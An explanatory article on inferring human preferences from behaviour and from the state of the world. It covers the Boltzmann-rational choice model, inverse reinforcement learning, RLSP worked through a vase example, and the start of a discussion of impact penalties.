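# Inferring human preferences from the state of the world: the Boltzmann-rational model and its limits

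## Reward, behaviour and the Boltzmann-rational model

Preference inference is the problem of working out what people want from evidence of what they have done. It matters in robotics and artificial intelligence because designers usually give a machine its goal as a reward function, which is hard to write correctly. A reward function scores each state of the environment by how much people want it. A program can instead estimate this function from human behaviour, but to do so it needs a theory of how people's preferences relate to their actions. The usual theory is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people mostly pick the better option and are less likely to make a mistake the more reward it would lose.

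### A room with a vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells. Alice asks her household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase on the shortest path. The robot was rewarded only for being at the door, and it walked over the vase and broke it. It had a complete model of the room and could predict the breakage, but under its reward function a broken vase was no worse than a whole one.

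Every reward function has this weakness, because anything the designer leaves out gets a weight of zero and is treated as if it didn't matter. Amodei and colleagues had used a vase to make the same point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). A designer who worries about the vase can add a penalty for knocking it over, but may not be able to list every possible disruption.

The preferences that designers forget to specify tend to be ones that the environment already satisfies. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, imagine a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves. While rushing, it might track dirt across the furniture or knock over a cabinet of wine bottles. Nobody thinks to forbid this, because someone giving an order thinks about what should change. People are used to clean furniture and upright bottles, and there are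 far too many such things to name. Because the room already satisfies these forgotten preferences, its state may hold evidence about them.

Researchers describe a room like Alice's as a Markov decision process. A state records everything relevant at one moment, such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the robot can do, such as taking a step or staying put. The dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Stepping onto the vase's cell leads with certainty to a state with a broken vase, and no action leads back. Features are measured properties of a state, written f(s), and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

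r(s) = θ·f(s) = θ₁ × (broken vases) + θ₂ × (standing on carpet) + θ₃ × (at the purple door)

Alice's instruction corresponds to the weights θ = (0, 0, 1), but her preferences are closer to (−1, 0, 1). A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete walk to the door. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

In an invented example, the missing weight changes which route earns more. The robot acts for ten steps and collects reward after each. The direct route breaks the vase at step two and reaches the door at step four. The detour reaches the door at step six without breaking anything. With weights (0, 0, 1), the direct route earns 7 and the detour 5. With (−1, 0, 1), the broken vase subtracts a point at each of nine steps, so the direct route earns −2 and the detour still earns 5.

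### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for good behaviour given a reward function. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. He and Andrew Ng published the first machine-learning methods for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng then treated the demonstrator's reward as a weighted sum of known features, which left only the weights to learn.

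Behaviour alone never determines the reward. If every weight is zero, all policies are equally good, so a reward of zero is consistent with anything Alice might do. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. Assuming optimality also causes a problem because people make mistakes. If Alice takes one pointless step, a program that assumes she is optimal must reject her true reward function, since no optimal agent with that reward would have taken the step.

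An IRL method therefore needs a model of how people choose, including how they fall short of the best choice, because the same behaviour supports different conclusions under different models. A detour around the vase is strong evidence that Alice values the vase if she always does what is best for her, but it is no evidence if she wanders at random.

### The Boltzmann-rational rule

The Boltzmann-rational model covers both of these cases and everything between them. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it, a person facing a set of options picks option c with probability

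P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the option and the sum runs over all the options c′ on offer, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β, the rationality parameter, sets how strongly choices favour the better option. For a choice between an option worth 1 and an option worth 2, the rule gives:

| β | Picks the option worth 1 | Picks the option worth 2 | Odds for the better option |
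|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 148 to 1 |

At β = 0 the person ignores reward, and as β grows towards infinity the probability that they choose the option with the highest reward approaches 1. The odds between two options equal exp(β × the difference in reward), so options worth 101 and 102 have the same odds as options worth 1 and 2. Multiplying β by some number therefore has the same effect as multiplying the difference in reward by that number. Options worth 1 and 6 at β = 1 give the same 148-to-1 odds as options worth 1 and 2 at β = 5, so a careless person with strong preferences can behave like a careful person with mild ones.

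Suppose Alice herself walks to the purple door and takes the detour, and the robot uses the rule to infer her reward function. Only the two routes above are available, and the robot initially considers two reward functions equally likely, the indifferent one (0, 0, 1) and the careful one (−1, 0, 1). At β = 1, an indifferent Alice would take the detour 12% of the time and a careful Alice 99.9% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she cares about the vase rises from 50% to 89%. How much the robot can infer from this one walk depends on β, since the probability stays at 50% at β = 0 and passes 99.99% at β = 5.

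### Where the rule came from

The Boltzmann-rational formula predates its use in robotics. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce published a condition on choice probabilities called the choice axiom. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) states that, under this axiom, the probability of choosing a from a menu A equals the probability that the choice falls within a smaller menu B, which is part of A and includes a, times the probability of choosing a from B alone. Someone who follows the axiom picks tea from a full drinks menu as often as they would pick a hot drink from that menu and then tea from the hot drinks alone. Equivalently, the odds of choosing tea over coffee stay the same whether or not the café also sells juice.

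Luce proved that if no option ever has zero probability, choices obey his choice axiom exactly when each option can be assigned a number such that the exponential formula gives the choice probabilities. His theorem guarantees only that such numbers exist. Reward learning depends on the further assumption that they equal β times a reward.

The formula can also be derived by assuming that a person always chooses what looks best but sees it imperfectly. Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and that people pick the option with the largest total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the double exponential distribution, a skewed bell curve, the resulting choices satisfy Luce's axiom. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) credits that result to Holman and Marley,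 and proves that no other distribution satisfies the axiom when an experiment includes choices among three options as well as pairs. Economists call the same formula the multinomial logit model.

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir brought the rule into IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the worth of an option on a menu with the worth of an action in a state. This worth, written Q, is the total reward that a person can expect after taking the action and behaving perfectly from then on. They made the probability of an action proportional to exp(αQ), with α in the role of β. They called this a "Boltzmann-type distribution", after the physics formula that relates the probability of a state to its energy, with 1/α as the temperature. Multiplying these probabilities over all observed actions, and then by a prior, gives each candidate reward function a probability.

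Ramachandran and Amir tested the Bayesian method on random environments of 10 to 1,000 states with two simulated demonstrators. One was a learning program that they stopped before it reached the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both demonstrators, the method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. The short-sighted planner is the stronger test because its errors were systematic, while the model assumes random ones, but its planning depth was only slightly below the full horizon.

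Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the exponential form from the statistical principle of maximum entropy. Many patterns of behaviour reproduce a demonstrator's average feature counts, such as the average number of vases broken per walk. The principle selects the most random of them because it assumes the least beyond the data. Their model applies the principle to whole trajectories, which distorts its predictions when outcomes depend partly on chance. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a choice between a long, safe path and a risky shortcut. A lucky trip down the shortcut earns a high reward, so the formula gives it a high probability, as though the traveller could choose to be lucky, and the model therefore predicts risk-seeking behaviour.

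Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the fault by measuring the randomness of each action given only the states the person has seen so far. The word "causal" refers to this restriction, under which future events cannot influence a present choice. They also proved that the resulting model has the smallest worst-case error, measured logarithmically, among predictors with the same information.

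### From one choice to a sequence

A walk across a room is a chain of choices, and the worth of each step depends on the steps after it. The 2010 model handles this with the soft Bellman equations, named after Richard Bellman's method for computing optimal decisions. In the notation that Shah and colleagues use for Alice, lightly simplified, they are:

Qₜ(s, a) = θ·f(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

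Vₜ(s) = ln Σ exp(Qₜ(s, a))

πₜ(a | s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s))

Qₜ(s, a) is the worth of taking action a in state s at time t. It equals the reward of the present state, θ·f(s), plus the expected worth of the next state s′ under the dynamics. Vₜ(s) is the worth of being in state s at time t. The sum in its formula runs over all available actions, and ln is the natural logarithm. The policy πₜ(a | s) is the probability that Alice takes action a in state s at time t. It is the Boltzmann-rational rule again, with Q as the worth of each action and V as the term that makes the probabilities add up to one.

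The computation runs backwards from the last step, where Q is just the reward of the state because no steps follow. That gives V for the last step, which gives Q for the step before, and so on to the beginning. If Alice dislikes broken vases, a broken vase lowers the reward by a point at every remaining step, so a state with a broken vase has a low V. Stepping onto the vase's cell therefore has a low Q, and routes leading there become less likely from several cells away.

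Bellman's own method has the same structure, but with V equal to the largest Q. The Boltzmann model replaces that maximum with a softened one, the logarithm of summed exponentials. For actions worth 1 and 2, the softened maximum is 2.31 and the ordinary maximum is 2. A chooser at β = 1 gets an average value of 1.73, and the other 0.58 is a bonus for the randomness of the choice. The bonus can be large, since a state with ten actions worth 0 has a soft value of ln 10, or 2.30. V is therefore mainly useful for predicting behaviour and is only a loose measure of how well off Alice is.

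β has disappeared from these equations because it equals 1 in them. Multiplying every weight in θ by five has the same effect as setting β to 5. The equations also differ from Ramachandran and Amir's version in their view of the future, since they take Alice's later choices to be as noisy as her present one. Where chance plays no part, as in the vase room, they reduce to a simple result that Gleave and Toyer derive: the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The calculation with two routes was a case of this.

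### Why researchers use it

The model's main attraction is that it gives every possible action some probability, so a mistake by Alice makes her true reward function less likely without ruling it out. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey showed the practical difference with a simulated helicopter. They added noise to an optimal controller to produce five flawed demonstrations of hovering, then learned a cost function from them in two ways. An earlier method, which looked for a cost function that made the demonstrations optimal, did poorly because no such function existed. The controller built from the maximum causal entropy model did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. The test favoured this model somewhat, since the flaws were random noise of roughly the kind it assumes.

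The model is also convenient to fit. A program repeatedly adjusts the weights θ in the direction that makes the recorded behaviour more probable. Ziebart and colleagues proved that this direction, the gradient, is the observed feature counts minus the counts the model predicts. If Alice's walks break no vases and the model with its current weights predicts 0.4 per walk, the gradient for the vase weight is −0.4, so the weight goes down. With a linear reward and recorded trajectories, the problem is convex, so standard methods reach the best-fitting weights without getting stuck on a worse answer. According to Gleave and Toyer, methods in this family had scaled to learning from images and to simulated robot control by 2022, while full Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments. The approach remains standard: the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) covers the 2008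 method, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the causal principle to games with very large populations.

Noisy choices can carry more information than perfect ones. A perfect chooser always takes the better route, however small its advantage, so an observer learns the order of the options but not the size of the gap between them. A Boltzmann-rational chooser errs more often when the gap is small, so an observer can estimate the gap from the error rate. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative about the reward than perfect behaviour. In their simulations with small random environments, demonstrators at β = 10 allowed better inference than perfect ones. The benefit depends on the robot having the right model of the demonstrator,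 and real people also err in systematic ways that no value of β describes.

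## The case for inferring preferences from a single state

IRL learns from recorded behaviour, but a robot that starts work in Alice's room has no record of what she did before it arrived. It can only see the room as she left it. Shah and colleagues argue that the room is still evidence of her preferences, because she has been acting in it for some time and has arranged it to suit herself. If Alice wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it, and if she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. The vase is whole, so the most likely explanation is that she wants it whole and has been walking around it.

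The same reasoning can reveal jobs for the robot. A basket of apples beside an apple tree suggests that Alice wants apples picked, since someone must have put them there. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) call this source of information effectively free, because nobody has to give a demonstration or rate the robot's work. They also note that if Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, a robot could hardly tell from the mess how clean he would like it to be.

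### Effort as evidence

The argument depends on the effort it takes to bring a state about. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) illustrates this with a house of cards, which any visitor knows not to knock down. The visitor knows this because a house of cards takes a lot of work to build, and nobody would do that work without caring about the result. Evolution can't have taught people this rule, since hunter-gatherers did not come across houses of cards.

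A state that takes effort to maintain is much stronger evidence of someone's preferences than one that arises without effort. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that a vase gets dusty under almost any reward function Alice might have, so the dust is no reason to think she likes dusty vases. But few reward functions would lead her to take the care needed to keep a vase intact in a busy room.

People seem to reason in this way about rooms. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 participants 23 small gridworld rooms, each with a pile of cookie crumbs on the floor. Participants judged which of three corners the unseen visitor had been heading for and, in rooms with several doors, which door the visitor had used. The researchers compared these answers with those of a program that gave efficient paths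 through the room a higher probability, using a Boltzmann-type rule, and kept the paths that crossed the crumbs. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the average human judgment and matched people's uncertainty as well as their best guesses. The researchers told participants that each visitor walked directly to one corner, so the experiment didn't test whether people would assume this themselves. The results are also evidence of how observers reason, not of whether their conclusions are true.

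### Summing over possible pasts

Shah and Krasheninnikov first describe an ideal method that no computer could run. For every possible reward function, the robot would simulate everything Alice might have done and check whether the result matches the room. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) is a practical version for small environments. It builds on maximum causal entropy IRL, the 2010 model whose soft Bellman equations give Alice's policy.

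RLSP assumes that Alice acted for T time steps and that the robot arrived at time 0. Her trajectory τ runs from a starting state at time −T to the observed state s₀. If the robot had a recording of τ, its probability under the weights θ would be

p(τ | θ) = p(starting state) × Π πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Π denotes the product over all time steps. Each term combines Alice's policy with the dynamics, and only the policy depends on θ.

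The robot has no recording, so it adds up the probabilities of every trajectory that ends in the room it sees:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over all τ that end in s₀

This is the likelihood of the observed state, and RLSP searches for the θ that maximizes it. Shah and colleagues note that the problem is an instance of IRL from summary data, in which the observer has only a summary of the behaviour.

Economists also apply the logit model to choices over time, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the result matches the soft Bellman equations. In those models the person chooses perfectly, and her choices look random only because the observer can't see everything she responds to. Alice, for example, may have stepped carelessly because the phone was ringing. The probabilities are the same as if she made mistakes, so RLSP doesn't have to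 assume that she does.

### Three choices and a vase

A small invented example shows the whole calculation. Alice starts with an intact vase and makes three choices, each either careful or careless. One careless choice breaks the vase permanently. Each time step is worth θ to her if the vase is broken and 0 if it is intact. Nothing else matters to her, and β is 1.

The soft Bellman equations are easier to follow here with x = e^θ and with the exponential of each state's value, e^V, in place of V itself:

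| Moment | e^V if the vase is intact | e^V if the vase is broken |
|---|---|---|
| After the third choice | 1 | x |
| Before the third choice | 1 + x | 2x² |
| Before the second choice | 1 + x + 2x² | 4x³ |
| Before the first choice | 1 + x + 2x² + 4x³ | (the vase starts intact) |

Each entry in the intact column is the sum of the two entries in the row above, because a careful choice leads to the intact state and a careless choice to the broken one. Each entry in the broken column is 2x times the entry above it, because the vase stays broken whatever Alice chooses.

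The probability that Alice is careful at any moment is the intact entry after the choice divided by the intact entry before it. For the third choice this is 1/(1 + x). Multiplying the three probabilities cancels everything in between and leaves

p(intact | θ) = 1 / (1 + x + 2x² + 4x³)

Counting trajectories gives the same answer. Three choices make eight possible pasts. The vase stays intact in one of them. It breaks at the last choice in one, at the second in two, and at the first in four. These four cases give the four terms of the sum, with one factor of x for each time step the vase spends broken.

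Suppose the robot considers three values of θ and thinks them equally likely before it looks at the vase:

| θ | Alice's attitude | Probability that the vase ends up intact | Robot's belief if it finds the vase intact | Robot's belief if it finds the vase broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Wants it whole | 0.544 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0 | Indifferent | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 1 | Wants it broken | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.43 |

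An intact vase raises the probability that Alice values it from a third to about 0.80, because she would rarely have left it intact if she were indifferent. A broken vase is much weaker evidence of her preferences. The vase breaks in seven of the eight possible pasts, so an indifferent Alice would probably have broken it too, and indifference remains almost as likely as a wish to see it broken.

An intact vase is stronger evidence the longer Alice has been acting. If she makes ten choices instead of three, she still leaves the vase intact 43% of the time when θ = −1, but only 0.1% of the time when she is indifferent. These figures assume that an indifferent Alice tosses a coin at every step. Real people who don't care about a vase still have reasons not to trip over it, which the example leaves out.

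It also has an artificial ending. At θ = −1, Alice is careful with probability 0.89 at the first choice, 0.83 at the second and 0.73 at the third, because a vase that breaks later stays broken for fewer steps before the end. RLSP likewise treats the robot's arrival as the end of Alice's plans, although she will go on living with the vase.

### Following the gradient

With three candidate values the robot can simply compare them. With many weights it has to search, and RLSP does this by gradient ascent, the same step-by-step adjustment of θ that earlier IRL methods use. Shah and colleagues show that the gradient for the observed state is

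∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

The last term is the gradient ordinary IRL would use if the robot had a recording of that one trajectory. The first term is the trajectory's probability given the observed room and the current θ. RLSP therefore averages the IRL gradient over every past Alice might have had, weighting each by its probability.

In the vase example, all eight pasts are equally likely at θ = 0, and the model predicts an average of 17/8, or 2.125, time steps with a broken vase. The gradient for each past is its actual number of broken steps minus this prediction. Seven pasts end with a broken vase. One has a gradient of −1.125, two have −0.125 and four have 0.875. Their average is 0.30, so finding the vase broken raises θ slightly. Only one past ends with an intact vase, and its gradient is −2.125, so finding the vase intact lowers θ by seven times as much.

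Lindner and colleagues describe the two terms in this subtraction as "what the human must have done" and what she would do if she had the current reward function, and learning stops when the two match.

When chance affects the outcome, the subtraction needs a correction. Suppose Alice moves the vase to a new shelf, knowing there is a small risk that it will slip. If it slips and breaks, a plain comparison of feature counts treats the breakage as something she chose. The standard IRL gradient doesn't need this correction because good and bad luck cancel out over many recordings. RLSP learns from only one state, so Shah and colleagues derived an exact gradient that evaluates each action by its expected results.

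Listing every past would be hopeless in all but the smallest rooms. With five actions and 20 time steps there are already about 95 trillion sequences of actions. RLSP avoids the list through dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller ones. It first works backwards to find Alice's policy and the quantity Fₜ(s), the total of each feature that she can expect to accumulate from state s onwards. These give a score for each action:

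gₜ(s, a) = f(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Fₜ₊₁(s′) − Fₜ(s)

The score is the feature total Alice can expect after taking action a, minus the total she could expect before choosing. A careful first action has a negative score for broken vases because it lowers the expected number of steps with a broken vase.

The algorithm then works forwards through time. For each state it keeps the probability pₜ(s) that Alice is there and a running total Gₜ(s), which combines the scores of all the ways she could have got there:

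Gₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) [pₜ(s) gₜ(s, a) + Gₜ(s)]

The sum runs over every state and action that could lead to s′. At time 0, dividing G by p for the observed state gives the gradient. For the intact vase at θ = 0, the forward pass looks like this:

| Choices made | p(intact) | Score of the latest careful choice | G | G divided by p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.875 | −0.438 | −0.875 |
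| 2 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.406 | −1.625 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.5 | −0.266 | −2.125 |

The last figure equals the gradient from the direct count. The computation grows linearly with the number of time steps, even though the number of possible pasts grows exponentially. The method still has to visit every possible state, so in this form it works only in environments with few enough states to list.

Summing over possible pasts also removes the guarantee of convexity that the problem had with recorded trajectories, so gradient ascent can settle on weights that are only locally optimal.

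### The prior and the scale of the answer

No finite θ is best for the intact vase. A Boltzmann-rational Alice always has some chance of breaking it by mistake, so the model's expected breakage is above zero at every θ, while the observed past contains no breakage. The gradient is therefore always negative, and the search pushes θ towards minus infinity. Taken literally, this would mean that Alice would give up anything else to save the vase.

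A prior prevents this by making extreme weights improbable. Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian (bell-curve) prior and add the slope of its logarithm to the gradient. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that slope is −θ. The search then stops where −θ equals the predicted number of broken steps, at about θ = −0.92. The vase makes θ negative, but its size depends largely on the prior. A prior five times as wide moves the answer to −2.53.

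The scale of θ is also ambiguous because β and θ affect Alice's policy only through their product. With β written out, the soft Bellman equations make her policy proportional to exp(βQ) and define V as (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ). Multiplying both Q and V by β recovers the original equations with βθ in place of θ. In the vase example, x becomes e^(βθ), so the vase is intact with probability 0.544 whether θ is −1 and β is 1, or θ is −0.2 and β is 5. We cannot distinguish these two cases by observing the room. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) has the same product in its formula for whole trajectories, where β multiplies the weighted features.

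*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) treats it as a defect that the size of the reward a designer assumes determines how purposeful or random the person appears. It argues for a model of rationality that gives the same result when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number. RLSP instead fixes β at 1 and relies on the prior to constrain the size of the reward. If the robot assumed β = 5 and kept the standard normal prior, its best estimate of θ for the intact vase would be −0.51 instead of −0.92.

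The scale of the inferred reward matters when the robot also has instructions to follow. Shah and colleagues have the robot maximise the inferred reward plus λ times the reward in its instructions. λ sets how much harm to the room the robot will accept to get its task done. Since the inferred reward has no natural scale, they have to tune λ by hand.

They also tried putting the instruction into the prior, by centring the bell curve on the specified weights instead of on zero. They explain that this is less principled than it looks, because such a prior amounts to a belief that Alice has been pursuing the goal she has just given the robot. She probably gave the instruction because she wants something to change, so her earlier goal was likely different. In their tests the two methods performed about equally well.

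A single best θ also doesn't show how uncertain the robot should be. Shah and colleagues describe a second version of the algorithm that samples many values of θ from the posterior, much as Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method does. The robot could use those samples to find which weights are still uncertain given the state of the room, and ask Alice about them. In early trials this version was slower and noisier, and they did not test it further.

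### Carpets and other things that keep no trace

The vase room also has carpets, and RLSP can learn little about whether Alice likes walking on them. Suppose that each of her three choices is between stepping on the carpet and stepping on the bare floor, and that the carpet looks the same afterwards. The final room is then the same whatever weight she puts on carpets, so the observed state has probability 1 under every θ and observing it doesn't change the robot's beliefs.

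The evidence isn't always zero, because where Alice ends up can suggest which route she took. In the vase room, RLSP gave carpets a small positive weight because most routes to Alice's door crossed them, so the weight reflects the room's layout more than any preference she has for carpets.

Jeon and colleagues imagine a goal that people can reach by a paved path or across a carpet that shows footprints. If the carpet is pristine, people must have been avoiding it, and the robot can reasonably avoid it too. The inference works as it does for the vase, because careless steps would have left a lasting mark.

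The inference also depends on Alice having had the opportunity to affect the vase. Suppose there is an even chance that she spent her time in another part of the house, where she could not affect it. An indifferent Alice then leaves the vase intact 56% of the time and a careful one 77%. Finding it intact raises the probability that she values it from a third to only 0.42, compared with 0.80 when she was certainly in the room. In the gridworld tests, RLSP let the robot break a vase that lay far from any route Alice was likely to have taken.

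### Dynamics and features

These conclusions depend on the robot knowing how the environment works. If the vase were unbreakable plastic, it would be intact whatever Alice wanted, and each of the three attitudes should keep its probability of a third. A robot that mistook the plastic for glass would still calculate 0.80, and so would draw the wrong conclusion about Alice. A robot that didn't know dust settles by itself might conclude that someone had put it there on purpose.

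Psychologists have found that people's judgments depend on physical knowledge in the same way. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), in their review *Traces of Our Past*, report that people usually take an orderly arrangement as a sign that someone made it. When a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order, this tendency disappears and can even reverse.

RLSP starts with known dynamics and a hand-chosen list of features. Shah and colleagues call both "unrealistic assumptions", but argue that a robot that sees only a single state can't do without them. It can't learn from one snapshot how rooms change over time. It would have to learn the dynamics separately, for example while acting, and improve its guesses about the past as it learned. A robot can at least study the dynamics without knowing what Alice wants, because they are facts about the world.

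Features are harder to get from neutral observation, because choosing them requires a judgment about what might matter. In the vase room, the designer forgot to penalise broken vases but still supplied a feature that counts them. Listing things that people might care about is easier than assigning each one a weight, but RLSP cannot take a forgotten feature into account, just as an ordinary robot cannot take a forgotten penalty into account.

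Lindner and colleagues explain that a single state contains too little information to construct the right features. If the robot could learn any reward function, with a separate score for every state, it would probably learn a degenerate one that gives 1 to s₀ and 0 to everything else. If scaled up enough, this reward explains the observation very well, because an Alice who wanted exactly this room would have worked to produce it.

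The degenerate reward is 0 in every state except the observed one, so it can't guide a robot whose task changes the state. Suppose the robot finds an intact vase and a closed door, and Alice asks it to open the door. Once the door is open, the reward is 0 whether or not the vase is broken, so the robot has no reason to spare the vase. If the reward instead has a feature for broken vases with a negative weight, an open door with an intact vase scores higher than an open door with a broken one, even though the robot observed neither state.

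More data would help only up to a point, because even Alice's complete policy would not determine her reward function. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that her behaviour stays the same if a change to the reward raises the value of every action in a state equally. RLSP has far less information than a complete policy would provide. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used 110 million recorded trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, whereas a robot with one snapshot has to restrict itself to a few weights on sensible features.

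Lindner and colleagues therefore keep the reward linear but have a neural network learn the features beforehand from general experience of the environment. This removes the need to choose features by hand but doesn't guarantee that the learned features match things people care about.

### The state as one choice among many

Jeon and colleagues place the observed state within a general theory of feedback, which they call reward-rational implicit choice. They treat each kind of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, which may be explicit or implied. A grounding function maps each option to robot or human trajectories, so that the option has a reward, and the Boltzmann-rational rule then gives the probability of each choice. When Alice switches the robot off, for example, her implied options are to switch it off or to let it continue. The first maps to a trajectory in which the robot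 stops where it is, and the second to the trajectory it was about to carry out.

This scheme covers nine sources of information, including demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions, physical corrections and the state of the room. For the room, the options are all the states Alice could have left it in. The grounding function maps each state to the pasts that end there and treats those pasts as equally likely, so the value of a state is their average reward.

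Jeon and colleagues describe this as almost the same as RLSP's formula, but in the vase example the difference is considerable. An intact vase has one possible past, worth 0. A broken vase has seven, with an average of 17/7 broken steps. The probability that Alice leaves the vase intact becomes 1/(1 + exp(17θ/7)):

| θ | RLSP: p(intact) | RLSP: belief after seeing it intact | Jeon and colleagues: p(intact) | Jeon and colleagues: belief after seeing it intact |
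|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.544 | 0.80 | 0.919 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.500 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.05 |

In the version that averages over pasts, an indifferent Alice is as likely to leave the vase whole as broken, because she chooses between two outcomes. In RLSP she chooses between actions, and most sequences of actions break the vase, so an intact vase is evidence that she made an effort to avoid breaking it. Averaging loses this evidence because it discards the number of ways each state can come about. RLSP's sum keeps that number, which makes it the better formula for inferring preferences from a single state.

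The general scheme makes different kinds of evidence easy to combine. If each piece of feedback depends only on Alice's reward function, the robot multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind if necessary. Suppose the robot has found the vase intact and used RLSP to infer a 0.80 probability that Alice values it. The robot then heads for the vase, and Alice switches it off. Otherwise, the vase would have been broken for the last three time steps. With β = 1 and nothing else at stake, Alice would switch the robot off 95% of the time if she valued the vase and 50% of the time if she were indifferent. The probability that she values it therefore rises to 0.89.

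Researchers still use the scheme for feedback that people give on purpose. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds, including ratings, corrections and descriptions, but not to the state of the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to model demonstrations, comparisons and decisions to switch a robot off.

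An inferred reward needs to be combined with other information because a robot that followed it alone would mostly leave things as they are. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in his 2020 dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. The method assumes that Alice has already optimised the room, so the reward it finds will usually favour the room as it is. He argues that the state is most useful for learning what a robot should not change, which is also what people are most likely to forget to mention. He proposes using the state to form an initial belief about Alice's reward function, which the robot then updates as she gives instructions and corrections.

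Work on household robots supports using the state alongside other evidence. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 online workers arrange household objects in simulated pantries, fridges and other storage spaces, then tested how well programs predicted where each person would put further objects. Programs that used both the objects already on the shelves and the person's earlier arrangements did better than those that used only one of these sources. The researchers' own program has a language model summarise the earlier arrangements and doesn't simulate how anyone produced them. People were also less consistent than the fixed rules that earlier researchers had used to stand in for them, and often accepted several places for the same object. A robot that sees only one arrangement therefore can't easily tell whether a jar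 is on the only shelf its owner would accept or on one of several.

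## The case for penalising change instead

A robot that leaves a jar where it is doesn't need to know which shelf Alice would accept for it. Impact penalties build on this idea by lowering a robot's reward when it changes its environment, regardless of what people want. They don't require a model of how Alice behaves, whereas RLSP uses one to infer her preferences and can get them wrong if the model has errors.

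Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) make a strong argument for penalising change in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They assume that designers will watch what a robot does and correct its reward function when it goes wrong. This works for most mistakes, but if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. Such damage also obstructs many goals, probably including the correct one. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. A robot that stays able to pursue many different goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the correct one, even if nobody yet knows what it is.

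### What to compare the room with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give impact penalties a general form. In slightly different notation, the robot's total reward is

task reward − κ × d(s; s′)

Here s is the state the robot has produced, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and κ sets how heavily that departure is penalised. The penalty discourages change without forbidding it, so a robot will still break eggs to make an omelette, but it won't break a vase to save a few steps.

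The simplest version is the deviation penalty, which uses the observed state s₀ as its baseline and defines d as the distance between the features of s and s₀, ‖f(s) − f(s₀)‖. This penalty fails when things change by themselves. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. A robot penalised for every departure from the starting state has an incentive to take the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. They call this interference.

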